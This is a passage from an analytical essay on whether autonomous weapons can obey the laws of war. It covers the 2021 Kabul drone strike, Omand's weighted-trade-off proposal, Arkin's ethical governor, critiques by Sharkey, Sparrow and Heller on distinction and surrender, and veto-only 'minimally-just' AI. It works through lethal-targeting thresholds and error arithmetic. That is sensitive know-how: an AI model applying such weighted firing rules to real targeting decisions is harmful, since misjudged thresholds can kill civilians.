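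They had followed the car for eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group based in California and had spent the day on errands such as collecting his employer's laptop. According to a *New York Times* review of the redacted investigation, quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, analysts thought a package held explosives because it was handled carefully, and thought the driver was evading surveillance because he took an "erratic route".

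The summary in the US Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The investigators found no violation of the law of war. CBS News reported that the footage showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, and that nobody noticed the child at the time.

The strike involved two errors, and a machine might have corrected only one. Software that detects people could have flagged the child, because watching the car would not have distracted it. But the analysts believed Ahmadi was a bomber because of how they interpreted his behaviour. They had hours of video and correctly observed the car, the package and the route. More sensors would have given them more ambiguous behaviour to interpret, and a program that had learned to treat evasive driving as suspicious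 could have reached the same conclusion.

### Omand's weighted judgement

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, used to reject the idea that a machine could make such decisions lawfully. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones whose members included retired senior air force officers, ethicists and engineers. The commission concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions, and expected this to remain true "for the foreseeable future", in the words of CNAS's *University of Birmingham Report on Drones* (2014). In *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, Omand called for a clear diplomatic position against developing such weapons.

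Omand said at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026 that he had changed his mind and now thinks it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically in war. Engelsberg Ideas published his remarks as *Drone warfare with a moral code*. He says that before a strike a person has to ask whether the target is legitimate, how confident they are in the intelligence, what the military effect would be, how many civilian casualties to expect, what the alternatives are and whether there is time to wait. He describes these as "weighted trade-offs between competing values". Commanders would set the weights, the AI would find the best option under them, and the system would log everything so that others could audit the decision. He expects this to produce fewer errors than people make under fire.

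Arkin and colleagues designed their governor so that no amount of military value can override a prohibition, the way it could in a purely weighted system.

Omand gives no formula, but a simple example shows the difference. Suppose a commander values killing an enemy fighter at *V* points and counts killing a civilian as a loss of *C* points. If the software estimates a probability *p* that a man is a fighter, the expected score for shooting him is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*. The score is positive only when *p* is greater than *C* / (*V* + *C*).

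With *V* at 10 and *C* at 90, the software shoots only if it estimates a probability above 90% that the man is a fighter. Suppose intelligence then suggests that the man, if he is a fighter, is an important one, and *V* rises to 100. The required probability falls to about 47%, so the software could shoot a man who is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

This would conflict with the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I. The law balances civilian harm against military advantage only if the target itself is lawful. A designer could avoid the problem by combining the two approaches, so that the machine applies fixed prohibitions and a minimum level of certainty before it uses weights. Arkin's governor does this in a cruder form.

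Weights have advantages over Arkin's design. They let the software take into account whether an identification is fairly certain or nearly certain, and compare shooting now with waiting.

But a weighted system needs correct inputs just as much as fixed rules do. The people behind the Kabul strike believed the car was an imminent threat and did not know children were present. If they had entered those beliefs into Omand's system, it would have rated the strike's military value as high and the civilian harm as low. Almost any reasonable weights would then have favoured firing.

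The log would have helped investigators find the wrong inputs afterwards, although the Vincennes tapes did much the same for a human decision. Omand would hold the commander who set the weights accountable for a wrong decision. That makes sense if the weights were too permissive, but much less if they were reasonable and the software mistook a laptop for a bomb.

Omand attributes his change of mind to generative AI, AI agents and AI that can write complex code. This progress is a good reason to reconsider a judgement from 2014. However, the commission objected specifically that machines could not tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, and Omand cites no test in which a machine has done either. He also accepts that some settings are much easier than others, and contrasts a sea mine in a declared minefield with an autonomous weapon in a crowded city.

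### The missing error rates

Showing that machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers requires knowing how often each makes them, and the evidence about soldiers does not include that rate. The 10% in the Iraq survey is the share of troops who reported at least one act of mistreatment, not the share of their decisions that were wrong. If a soldier dealt with civilians 500 times on a deployment and mistreated someone once, that soldier's error rate would be 0.2%.

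Older figures have the same problem. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing noncombatants. Combining witnesses with perpetrators makes it impossible to count the crimes, because many men may have seen the same killing.

Iran Air 655 and the Kabul strike are well known because they went terribly wrong. Nobody investigates the thousands of occasions on which a crew correctly decides not to fire. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated the strike, repeatedly warned against generalising from a "very unique" case. The article still argues that the case raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Both views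 can be right, because a single case can expose a flaw without showing how common it is.

Governed machines have no comparable record either. Arkin's project tested its prototype in simulation. He said in *Ethical Robots* (Communications of the ACM) that researchers finish such a project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback".

Arkin has a reasonable reply to this objection. He presented the idea that machines could do better than soldiers as a hypothesis to test, and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the research would succeed. The human record leaves room for improvement, which is enough to justify the research but not deployment.

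The record also comes largely from conflicts unlike those for which Arkin proposes these machines. In Weng's (2017) interview with him, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that such systems should be used only in very narrow circumstances, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, and in high-intensity combat or wars between states rather than modern counterinsurgency. The Iraq survey describes troops fighting an insurgency, and the Kabul strike was an attempt to stop a suspected terrorist. So even if a machine would have behaved better in both cases, Arkin's limits would have ruled out using it.

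### When every weapon makes the same mistake

Two forces can have the same average error rate and still cause very different amounts of harm on a bad day. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each meet a farmer carrying a long tool, and each soldier has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a rifle. About ten of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 drones run the same program and receive nearly identical images, either almost all of them will get it wrong or almost none will, depending on whether the program misreads that kind of image.

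Human errors are not fully independent either. On the Vincennes, one wrong label shaped how the rest of the team interpreted the plane. Three other crew members supported the report that it was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Bad intelligence or a bad order can mislead thousands of soldiers at once. Still, soldiers differ in experience and temperament, so one of them may object, while identical programs lack those differences.

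Identical software is also easier to correct, because engineers who find a fault can update every drone, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one unit at a time. Arkin's group also designed an "ethical adaptor" that uses a simple model of guilt. As Arkin explained to Weng, if a weapon causes more damage than the robot estimated, the robot becomes less likely to fire again in similar circumstances. If the damage keeps exceeding its estimates, it stops attacking altogether. Arkin kept other forms of learning out of the military design because he did not want robots generalising about targets in the field.

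The adaptor could limit repeated errors in estimating blast damage, but it would help less with misidentification. If the robot classifies the farmer as an enemy, and still does so when it inspects the result, it will record a success. The adaptor can correct for the mistake only if someone else reports it. The US military had plenty of people who could do this after the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, but its first reviews still failed to establish the facts.

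### A person with the same sensors

Most of the advantages Arkin lists do not require the weapon to choose its own targets. A remotely piloted drone can also hold fire without endangering its pilot. Radar that sees through walls can send its images to a person's screen. A robot can report abuses without being armed. Comparing a future machine with an unaided soldier therefore credits autonomy with improvements that a human operator could also have.

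Crowe and the Kabul investigators recommended changes that would leave the decision with people. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look elsewhere for it. After Iran Air 655, Crowe recommended better displays, including an indication of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Kabul investigators recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike.

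Training can also improve human conduct. Warner and colleagues assessed a programme for an American brigade in Iraq in which officers led discussions of film clips, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers search a village. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed reported damaging or destroying property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5.0% of a different sample of 421 did. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

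The study had no untrained group from the same months, and some soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the 2006 survey as a fixed human standard for machines to beat.

Supporters of this view can point out that good information does not guarantee good decisions. The officer on the Vincennes did not look at the correct altitude on the console in front of him. The Kabul team had the child on video. Arkin adds that operators who kill from thousands of miles away may become numb to what they are doing. These are strong reasons for letting software block a human decision. But a governor could do this while a person still chose the targets, so a strike would need the approval of both.

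Such a double check could be very effective if the person and the software made different mistakes. If each wrongly approved 5% of attacks on civilians, and their errors were independent, both would approve only 0.25%. In practice the figure would be higher, because operators tend to defer to software and both would rely on the same sensors.

Omand argues that there will often be no time for a person to decide. In his Engelsberg Ideas article, he imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. He also argues that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that need no human decision to kill, and that European forces cannot be expected to face them without similar systems.

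The need to respond within seconds may be a good military reason for autonomy, but it removes part of Arkin's case, because a machine with so little time cannot wait, move closer or look again. The patience that would make a robot safer than a frightened soldier is possible mainly when there is also time to ask a person.

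## The case that machines cannot understand a battlefield

Having time to look again helps a machine only if it can make sense of what its sensors record. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that machines could not. He wanted a ban on free-ranging robots that select and kill targets themselves, because he believed they lacked adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a program could apply, and common sense. Progress since 2012 has affected these three gaps very differently.

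### Sensing, definitions and common sense

Robots in 2012 had cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers. Sharkey thought these might show that something was human, but not much else. Software could match still photographs of faces, but he doubted that it would work on moving people in the confusion of battle, and pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He also described the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that looks up each radar signal in a database and dives on the radar if the signal isn't friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

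Better sensors and more training images can close much of this gap. A camera could show the Harpy's operators or software that the building is a school. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another critic of these weapons, accepts that existing systems can tell a tank from a civilian car or truck. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) even suggests finding enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That might work in open battle, but it would also mistake the armed guards at the village clinic's gate for enemy troops.

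Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, goes further in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), arguing that machines can already recognise uniforms about as well as people can. He cites a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Shop photographs are weak evidence that machines can recognise muddy uniforms from a moving drone, but experiments can settle whether they can.

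Sharkey's complaint about definitions applies to the law as much as to the machine. A computer can carry out any procedure that can be written in a programming language, but nobody has written one for identifying a civilian. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Sharkey reads the 1949 Geneva Convention as relying on common sense.

Machine learning avoids part of this problem, because software can learn a category from labelled examples without a written definition. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 can also apply a word like "civilian" to a scene described in ordinary English. But learning from examples works only if the footage the software receives contains the facts that decide a person's status. If the ICRC's two weapon thieves look identical on film, any program that has only the footage must give both the same label, although only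 the one helping the enemy is a lawful target.

Suppose one in four such thieves is helping the enemy. A program that fires at all of them will be wrong three times out of four, and a program that fires at none will spare every lawful target. More footage of the same kind would improve the program's estimate of the one-in-four figure, but it would not show which thieves are helping the enemy. A person watching the same screen would do no better. Only different evidence, such as an intercepted phone call, would help.

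Sharkey argued that the third gap would remain even if robots could tell civilians from soldiers in uniform, because they would still lack "battlefield awareness or common sense reasoning". He expected limited progress in narrow settings within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing could achieve it. In a footnote, he allowed that a "black swan event" might change his mind.

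*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives examples of the background knowledge a weapon would need. In many war zones men carry rifles as a matter of honour, a decommissioned tank may be in a playground for children to climb on, and some of the armed troops in an area may be neutral peacekeepers. Sparrow found it difficult to imagine a computer making the necessary judgements without human-level general intelligence. Current general-purpose AI models handle a great deal of this background knowledge, so this part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2016. A model that can explain why children are climbing on a tank may still fail to spot them from the air, but that is a problem of recognition rather than common sense.

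Battlefield awareness is harder to supply because much of it is local and recent. A model trained months ago has no information about a militia changing sides last night. Someone could transmit the news to the weapon, but Sparrow says one of the main military attractions of autonomy is that weapons can operate without reliable communications. A weapon that can receive the news could often use the same connection to refer the decision to a person.

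Sharkey also criticised the words engineers use. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for a label that describes what a programmer hopes the code does. McDermott's remedy was to rename such a label something like "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed the program understood anything. In Arkin's rule on cultural landmarks, for example, the condition "TargetDiscriminated" sounds like a finding that the target is lawful, but it only means that a certainty score has reached a threshold. If the condition were called G0034, a reader would have to ask where the score came from.

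### Rules depend on earlier judgements

Sharkey called Arkin's governor a "back-end system" because it relies on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, turns this dependence into a more general objection. Irina Spiegel observes that someone or something must classify each case before the governor can apply its coded rules. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

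1. A rule against attacking people who are hors de combat protects a particular soldier only if the system has classified that soldier as hors de combat.
2. The rule itself does not explain how to recognise such a soldier.
3. Programmers can add another rule, for example that a soldier who drops his weapon and raises his hands is surrendering. But the system must then recognise a dropped weapon and raised hands.
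4. However many rules the programmers add, some recognition must therefore happen without a rule.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the governor cannot supply the judgement, however much it is improved. The judgement might come from another part of the machine. People recognise raised hands without consulting a rule, and a program trained on examples can do something similar. A measurement may be enough to identify a submarine with a distinctive acoustic signature.

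Spiegel accepts that machines already outperform most experts at context-dependent classification in some areas of medicine, such as radiology, and she thinks war robots could one day be statistically better soldiers. She also worries that people often cannot work out how a deep-learning system reached its classification. This undermines the explanations that Arkin's design offers operators. If a learned classifier determines who counts as a combatant, the readable rules explain only the last and easiest step.

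The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote *Is the Concept of an Ethical Governor Philosophically Sound?*, rejects the governor for other reasons. He also discussed the subject in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012) in a German student journal. Matthias cites two rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin reproduces in his book. One protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while the other permits attacks on enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering even civilian airliners, which would make the rules contradictory.

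Arkin's governor would resolve this conflict in the airliner's favour because its prohibitions take priority, but only if the software had classified the airliner as civilian. This raises Spiegel's problem again.

Matthias also asks who checks the code. Military officials write the rules of engagement in secret, programmers paid by the military translate them into code, and the enemy, who has the strongest interest in the result, never sees the program. Independent reviewers could solve this problem, but better machine perception would not.

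One proposed safeguard is for the machine to refer uncertain cases to a person. Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* that recognising a difficult ethical question takes the same kind of judgement as answering it, so a machine that lacks the judgement to answer cannot be trusted to refer the right cases. This overstates the point, because a medical student can notice that a scan looks odd without being able to interpret it, and engineers can program a weapon to refer every case with a low confidence score to an operator. But the objection does apply to the most dangerous mistakes, where the software gives the wrong label a high score and so does not refer the case.

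### Recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow grants that machines may distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but asks whether they could also pass the harder test of recognising when a soldier surrenders. Sparrow saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, because people can, but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

Recognising surrender is partly a problem of perception, because the machine has to detect a change in what someone is doing, such as dropping a weapon, leaving cover or raising both hands. The signals also vary between countries and types of military unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to signal this, and to make the signal so clear that missing it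 would be negligent or unreasonable. Surrender is also performative, like a promise, in that giving the signal changes the soldier's legal and moral status if the soldier sincerely means to stop fighting.

Heller replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so protection depends on how the soldier acts. A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps shooting remains a lawful target. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, soldiers usually surrender by laying down their arms and raising their hands, or by ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of their shelter. A ship's crew stops firing and lowers its flag. Heller argues that a machine could learn to recognise such a limited set of behaviours. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that some autonomous platforms already recognise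 gestures of surrender.

Heller is right that an attacker does not have to read minds. But the commentary describes what soldiers do "in general", and a person can surrender clearly in a way that no programmer anticipated. A soldier with one working arm can't raise both hands, and one without a white flag may wave a shirt. The Protocol also protects people whom the attacker *should* recognise as having surrendered, so a fixed list of gestures would be too narrow. A general-purpose model should handle unusual signals better, because its programmers do not have to anticipate each one.

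Even experts disagree about some surrender signals. Sparrow says there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender in air-to-air combat. The commentary that Heller quotes says the crew should waggle the wings while opening the cockpit, if possible. The programmer of an autonomous fighter would have to choose between these accounts before collecting training data.

Enemies may also pretend to surrender, which is a form of perfidy, the abuse of legal protection to gain an advantage. Sparrow warns that if a drone treats every raised hand as genuine, enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approaches and start fighting again after it leaves. Heller responds that people are no better at detecting such tricks, because if they were good at it, perfidy would have died out long ago. He also argues that soldiers must respect a clear surrender, even a suspicious one, until the person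 does something hostile, such as reaching for a weapon. A machine could watch for that movement and wait longer than a soldier who feared being shot.

That is a good answer for a single encounter. Sparrow's harder case is a unit that has tricked the drone once and now raises its hands again. To attack lawfully, the operator or machine would need great confidence that the first surrender was false and that the second is too. A cautious designer could make the drone accept the second surrender as well. The drone would then comply with the law, but the enemy could exploit it indefinitely.

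In a footnote, Sparrow imagines soldiers who surrender to a drone because they know it cannot detain them. If no human troops are nearby to take them into custody, he thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their surrender could be sincere and still make no difference to the war. If armies then began to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, it would be disastrous for soldiers who really wanted to stop fighting.

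Some writers hold that people can surrender only if the other side can accept the surrender and take control of them. On that view, soldiers could not surrender to most drones. Those drones would then not need to recognise surrender, but Sparrow thinks it would therefore be unethical to use them in many roles. Sending them out might resemble an order to give "no quarter", which the law forbids.

Better cameras will not enable a drone to take prisoners. Arkin's governor signals friendly forces to collect the prisoner, but this works only if the drone can contact them and they can reach the prisoner.

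### Proposed ways around the problem

Sparrow considers four proposals for making surrender easier to recognise or reducing the need for machines to recognise it:

| Proposal | How it would help | Sparrow's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a human before every attack | The human checks for surrender | The weapon cannot attack without communications or faster than a human can decide, so it loses much of its military value |
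| Limit the targets or the ammunition | The weapon attacks only uncrewed systems, only troops who are firing, or only enemy weapons, or it uses non-lethal force | Troops can stop firing when it approaches, a hit on a tank's gun can kill the crew, and rubber bullets sometimes kill |
| Issue surrender beacons | Troops send an agreed radio signal | Militias are unlikely to have them, and soldiers may lose them or find that they don't work |
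| Confine the weapon to certain kinds of combat | Tank crews and submarines have more recognisable ways to surrender | This excludes many useful roles, especially against infantry in cities or jungles |

Beacons would solve the problem of recognizing surrender only if armies agreed that no other signal counts when soldiers face a machine. A soldier who raised his hands but whose beacon had a dead battery would then be a legitimate target. Sparrow says it is contestable whether such a rule is acceptable, and he prefers to limit the weapons to suitable kinds of combat.

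He also asks whether an army could ever justify using a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender. A heavy torpedo may travel for up to forty minutes, and the enemy ship could surrender before it arrives. Sparrow regards that as a tragedy rather than a war crime if the target was legitimate at launch. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash" because the person who fires it can check a small number of targets first. An underwater drone that hunts for ships across a wide area is on a "long leash", and nobody checks whether a particular ship has surrendered.

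Giving a weapon more freedom to act also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose that each possible target has an independent 1% chance of having surrendered without the weapon detecting it. The chance of at least one undetected surrender is about 5% with five possible targets and about 63% with a hundred. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about such weapons even if the chance of hitting a surrendered target is low.

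How low is low enough depends on the standard. Sparrow sets out three: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. Arkin uses the first. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow objects that a soldier who wrongfully kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by pointing out that others kill three. Technology could eventually meet any of these standards, but that would not show which one to use. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024), a reply to such criticisms, adds that reliability is not a simple measure, because it also depends on the context and the user. The paper therefore offers little support to anyone on either side who wants a single pass mark.

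### Wounded and powerless fighters

Sparrow points out that a computer may struggle to distinguish an unconscious soldier, who cannot signal surrender, from one lying in ambush. Similarly, a warship may look normal on radar even when it is so badly holed that the whole crew is needed to keep it afloat.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law allows for gaps in an attacker's knowledge, because it judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. This principle is known as the Rendulic Rule, after a case tried following the Second World War. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and see injuries, so they must spare some wounded soldiers whom a pilot overhead could not reasonably identify. On this argument, what the law requires of a drone depends partly on its distance and sensors.

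The comparison with pilots is fair, but if poor sensors reduced an attacker's duties, an army could escape some of them by buying cheaper cameras. The ICRC rejects that excuse, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also accepts that a weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it. The law therefore allows for honest ignorance during an attack, but the attacker must still justify choosing a weapon with poor sensors.

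Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that a healthy, armed soldier can also be out of the fight. They imagine a column of tanks in the desert that meets enemy soldiers carrying only small arms. The soldiers cannot damage the tanks or call for help, and no friendly troops or civilians are nearby. Umbrello and Wood say the tank crews should arguably treat these soldiers as in their power and spare them. But if friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same soldiers could kill them and are lawful targets.

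They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper drone. If the drone, on its way to another target, passes over heavily armed fighters who cannot harm it, it should arguably leave them alone. If it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, it may attack the fighters. The fighters are the same in both cases, so a program that examined only them could not get both right.

This reading of the law is contestable. As Umbrello and Wood acknowledge, armies may lawfully attack soldiers asleep in their barracks, who are at least as defenceless. If the reading is correct, each type of weapon would need its own standard for recognising who is hors de combat, and commanders would have to adjust it as the situation changed. Some of this would be easy to program, since designers know how much armour a drone has, but it would be much harder to establish that the fighters have no hidden radio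 or that no patrol from their own side is about to arrive.

Umbrello and Wood say they are describing what the law requires, not what machines can do. In 2021 they considered the technical sophistication needed to meet those requirements still implausible, though not impossible.

### Civilians who fight part of the time

A farmer may fire a mortar in the morning and return to the fields in the afternoon. The farmer is a lawful target only while taking part in the fighting, so a machine has to recognise when that participation starts and ends. If it tracks the farmer's face and keeps the label "combatant" all day, it may kill a civilian whom it correctly identified as a fighter that morning. The programmer has to decide when the label expires, because the treaty does not specify a time.

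Sharkey argued in earlier work that recognising such fighters requires a human understanding of other people's intentions. Heller disagrees, because the ICRC's guidance looks at the objective purpose of an act rather than the person's state of mind, and many of its examples are visible acts, such as shooting at soldiers or carrying ammunition to the front line. A civilian who fires at troops is a lawful target whether the motive is conviction, fear or a need for money.

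But an objective purpose is not always visible. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* admits that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who lay roadside bombs can be hard to identify. Where fighters look like civilians, soldiers often have to hold their fire until someone commits a violent act, and the paper suggests that a machine could do the same. The machine would treat a person on a phone as a civilian unless it had conclusive evidence to the contrary.

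This answers the legal objection well because it fits the presumption of civilian status. It is less satisfying for an army, whose weapon would ignore the person directing the mortars. It also relies on the machine to interpret violent acts correctly. At the village clinic, a guard who aims a rifle at looters is defending patients, and the machine would need to recognize who the looters are.

Human Rights Watch offers a harder example. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting. Heller first argues that software may be able to tell a toy from a rifle, and that it could translate "put your toys down" faster than a foreign soldier could. But if the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing so clear, he concedes that a human would be better at recognising the children's behaviour as play.

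He immediately qualifies this concession by adding that the soldier may be terrified, may not have slept for 36 hours and may have just watched a friend die. The children may therefore die even though humans are able to understand the scene. His argument is about how often people fail, which the record of human conduct does not measure well.

Heller's concession may also be out of date. General-purpose models have improved since 2023 at the kind of common-sense interpretation needed to recognise play, fear and a parent's alarm. A fair test would show soldiers and models the same footage, including real attacks by fighters the same age as the children, and count both the children each would shoot and the attackers each would miss.

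### What better machines would leave unresolved

Some judgements about proportionality cannot be tested this way, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with. Sharkey distinguishes the hard problem of deciding whether to strike at all from the easy problem of reducing the damage by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for the easy problem, called "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might reduce the deaths to fifty.

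Heller accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage and weigh it against civilian harm, but thinks soldiers are no better at it. He may be right, since the law provides no common scale for comparing the two. The lack of a scale also weakens the claim that a machine could do better, because nobody can measure an error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. A more capable model might give more consistent or persuasive answers, but somebody would still have to decide how many deaths a given advantage could justify.

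Another reply is that the machine doesn't need to understand the battlefield if its commander does. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The commander knows this and aims the drone at the headquarters. The article argues that distinction applies to the commander's attack rather than to each of the drone's identifications. On this view, the drone is lawful if the bomb is, and the duty to minimise harm may even require its use.

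The comparison makes a strong case for the drone, since fewer people die, but it is less convincing as proof that the drone satisfies the duty of distinction. A bomb kills the cleaner because he is near a target, while the drone shoots him because it mistakes him for one. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow suggests that if an autonomous weapon is simply a weapon, launching it is most naturally an attack on everything it might strike. The cleaner would then be one of the people under attack, and the commander would have known in advance that the drone was likely to mistake someone like him for a soldier. The argument for the drone also depends on a predictable error rate and a building whose occupants the commander knows, and a commander has neither when a drone searches a town for targets.

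Sparrow's deepest objection, in *Robots and respect*, is that even in war a killer should relate to the victim as a person, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If a robot chooses the victim, no human being has considered whether that individual should die. This objection does not depend on the robot making errors, and the paper concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate and might outperform people against ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area.

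Heller answers that the robot decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people chose. Sparrow concedes that the strongest version of the objection works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool, the objection depends on what societies regard as respectful treatment of an enemy, and such conventions can change. Neither more accurate sensors nor a governor that received perfect information would affect either version.

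## The case for narrow rules in restricted settings

The middle group in this dispute wants to limit the weapon's task to what machines can recognise. One way is to narrow the rules, so that the software looks only for a few protected things and a person makes the other judgments. A machine that cannot tell a clinic guard from a fighter may still recognise the red crescent on the clinic's roof. Another way is to narrow the setting, so that the weapon rarely encounters anything hard to classify. Software already shoots down missiles flying at warships, for example.

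### A weapon that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018), two researchers in Australia, propose AI with narrower rules, which they call "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. They contrast it with "maximally-just" AI, which is designed to work out everything the law permits or requires. They name Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of maximally-just AI.

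With MinAI, a person chooses the target and the weapon receives the target data from outside, rather than looking for lawful targets itself. As the weapon approaches, its software examines the area that the strike would affect. If the software detects a protected object or behaviour that the targeting team did not expect, the weapon disregards the order, follows a preset fail-safe and logs the event. The software checks for a short, fixed list of things, including emblems such as the red cross, stored locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and signs of surrender.

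The proposed fail-safe needs more thought. A drone can fly home, but a missile seconds from impact must still come down, and in a city there may be no harmless place within reach.

The main attraction is that the device can stop a strike but never start one. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, set out every combination of what is really there, what the operator perceives and what the machine perceives. If the operator recognises a protected object, nobody fires. The device matters only when the operator has decided to go ahead:

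| What is there | What the device perceives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something protected | Something protected | The device stops an unlawful strike |
| Something protected | Nothing protected | The unlawful strike goes ahead, as it would have without the device |
| A lawful target | Something protected | The force loses a lawful strike |
| A lawful target | Nothing protected | The lawful strike goes ahead |

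Even a poor detector can be worth having. Suppose operators wrongly approve strikes on 5% of the protected sites they consider, and the device detects 40% of the sites they miss. The device would then cut wrongful strikes from 5% to 3% of those sites. A fully autonomous weapon relying on the same detector would carry out 60% of the strikes it proposed on protected sites.

The device also avoids the hardest parts of Arkin's design, since it does not estimate military advantage, interpret rules of engagement or decide who is a combatant. Galliott and Scholz argue that a full governor's more elaborate logic creates more chances of a fatal error, especially where interests conflict.

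This case assumes that operators stay as careful as before. If they came to rely on the device and wrongly approved 10% of strikes on protected sites, 6% would get through, which is worse than having no device.

### Tests of protective software

Devitt and colleagues show a standard object detector finding red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. In trials for an Australian government-funded research centre, two companies' software also labelled a person with a white flag, another with hands behind their head, and two people with their hands raised and a rifle lying away from them. These images show successes without giving error rates, so they establish only that such detection is possible.

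The idea has also led to a commercial product, Athena AI, which looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that Athena AI's developers began with difficult scenarios from a former military legal officer. They then worked with lawyers and philosophers on a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. The paper describes a careful design process, but it does not give detection rates either.

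Athena AI alerts an operator but does not block the strike, and this distinction matters when interpreting the most direct test of its effect on people. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which took place in 2024. Participants in simulated battlefield scenarios chose whether to shoot or hold fire, with or without the software's labels on the screen. In fairly simple situations, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect on their choices.

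That is mildly reassuring about over-reliance, but discouraging for software that only gives advice, because such software can't save anyone without changing decisions. A veto would not have to persuade the operator, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one would work. It also doesn't show what happens when the situation is unclear, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

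### Unmarked people and false emblems

Most civilians carry no emblem. The car in Kabul would not have matched anything on MinAI's list.

Devitt and colleagues' own evidence strengthens this objection. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Commanders knowingly accepted the harm in some of them, but the vast majority were mistakes in which attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or took civilians for combatants. Software that detects emblems and surrender would not intervene in most such cases unless the civilians were near a protected building.

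Hospitals are a much better case for the device. American forces hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. According to Devitt and colleagues, the hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, but the attackers still believed they were striking military targets. Most of the attacks in Yemen were against targets identified at short notice, when staff have little time to consult the list of protected sites.

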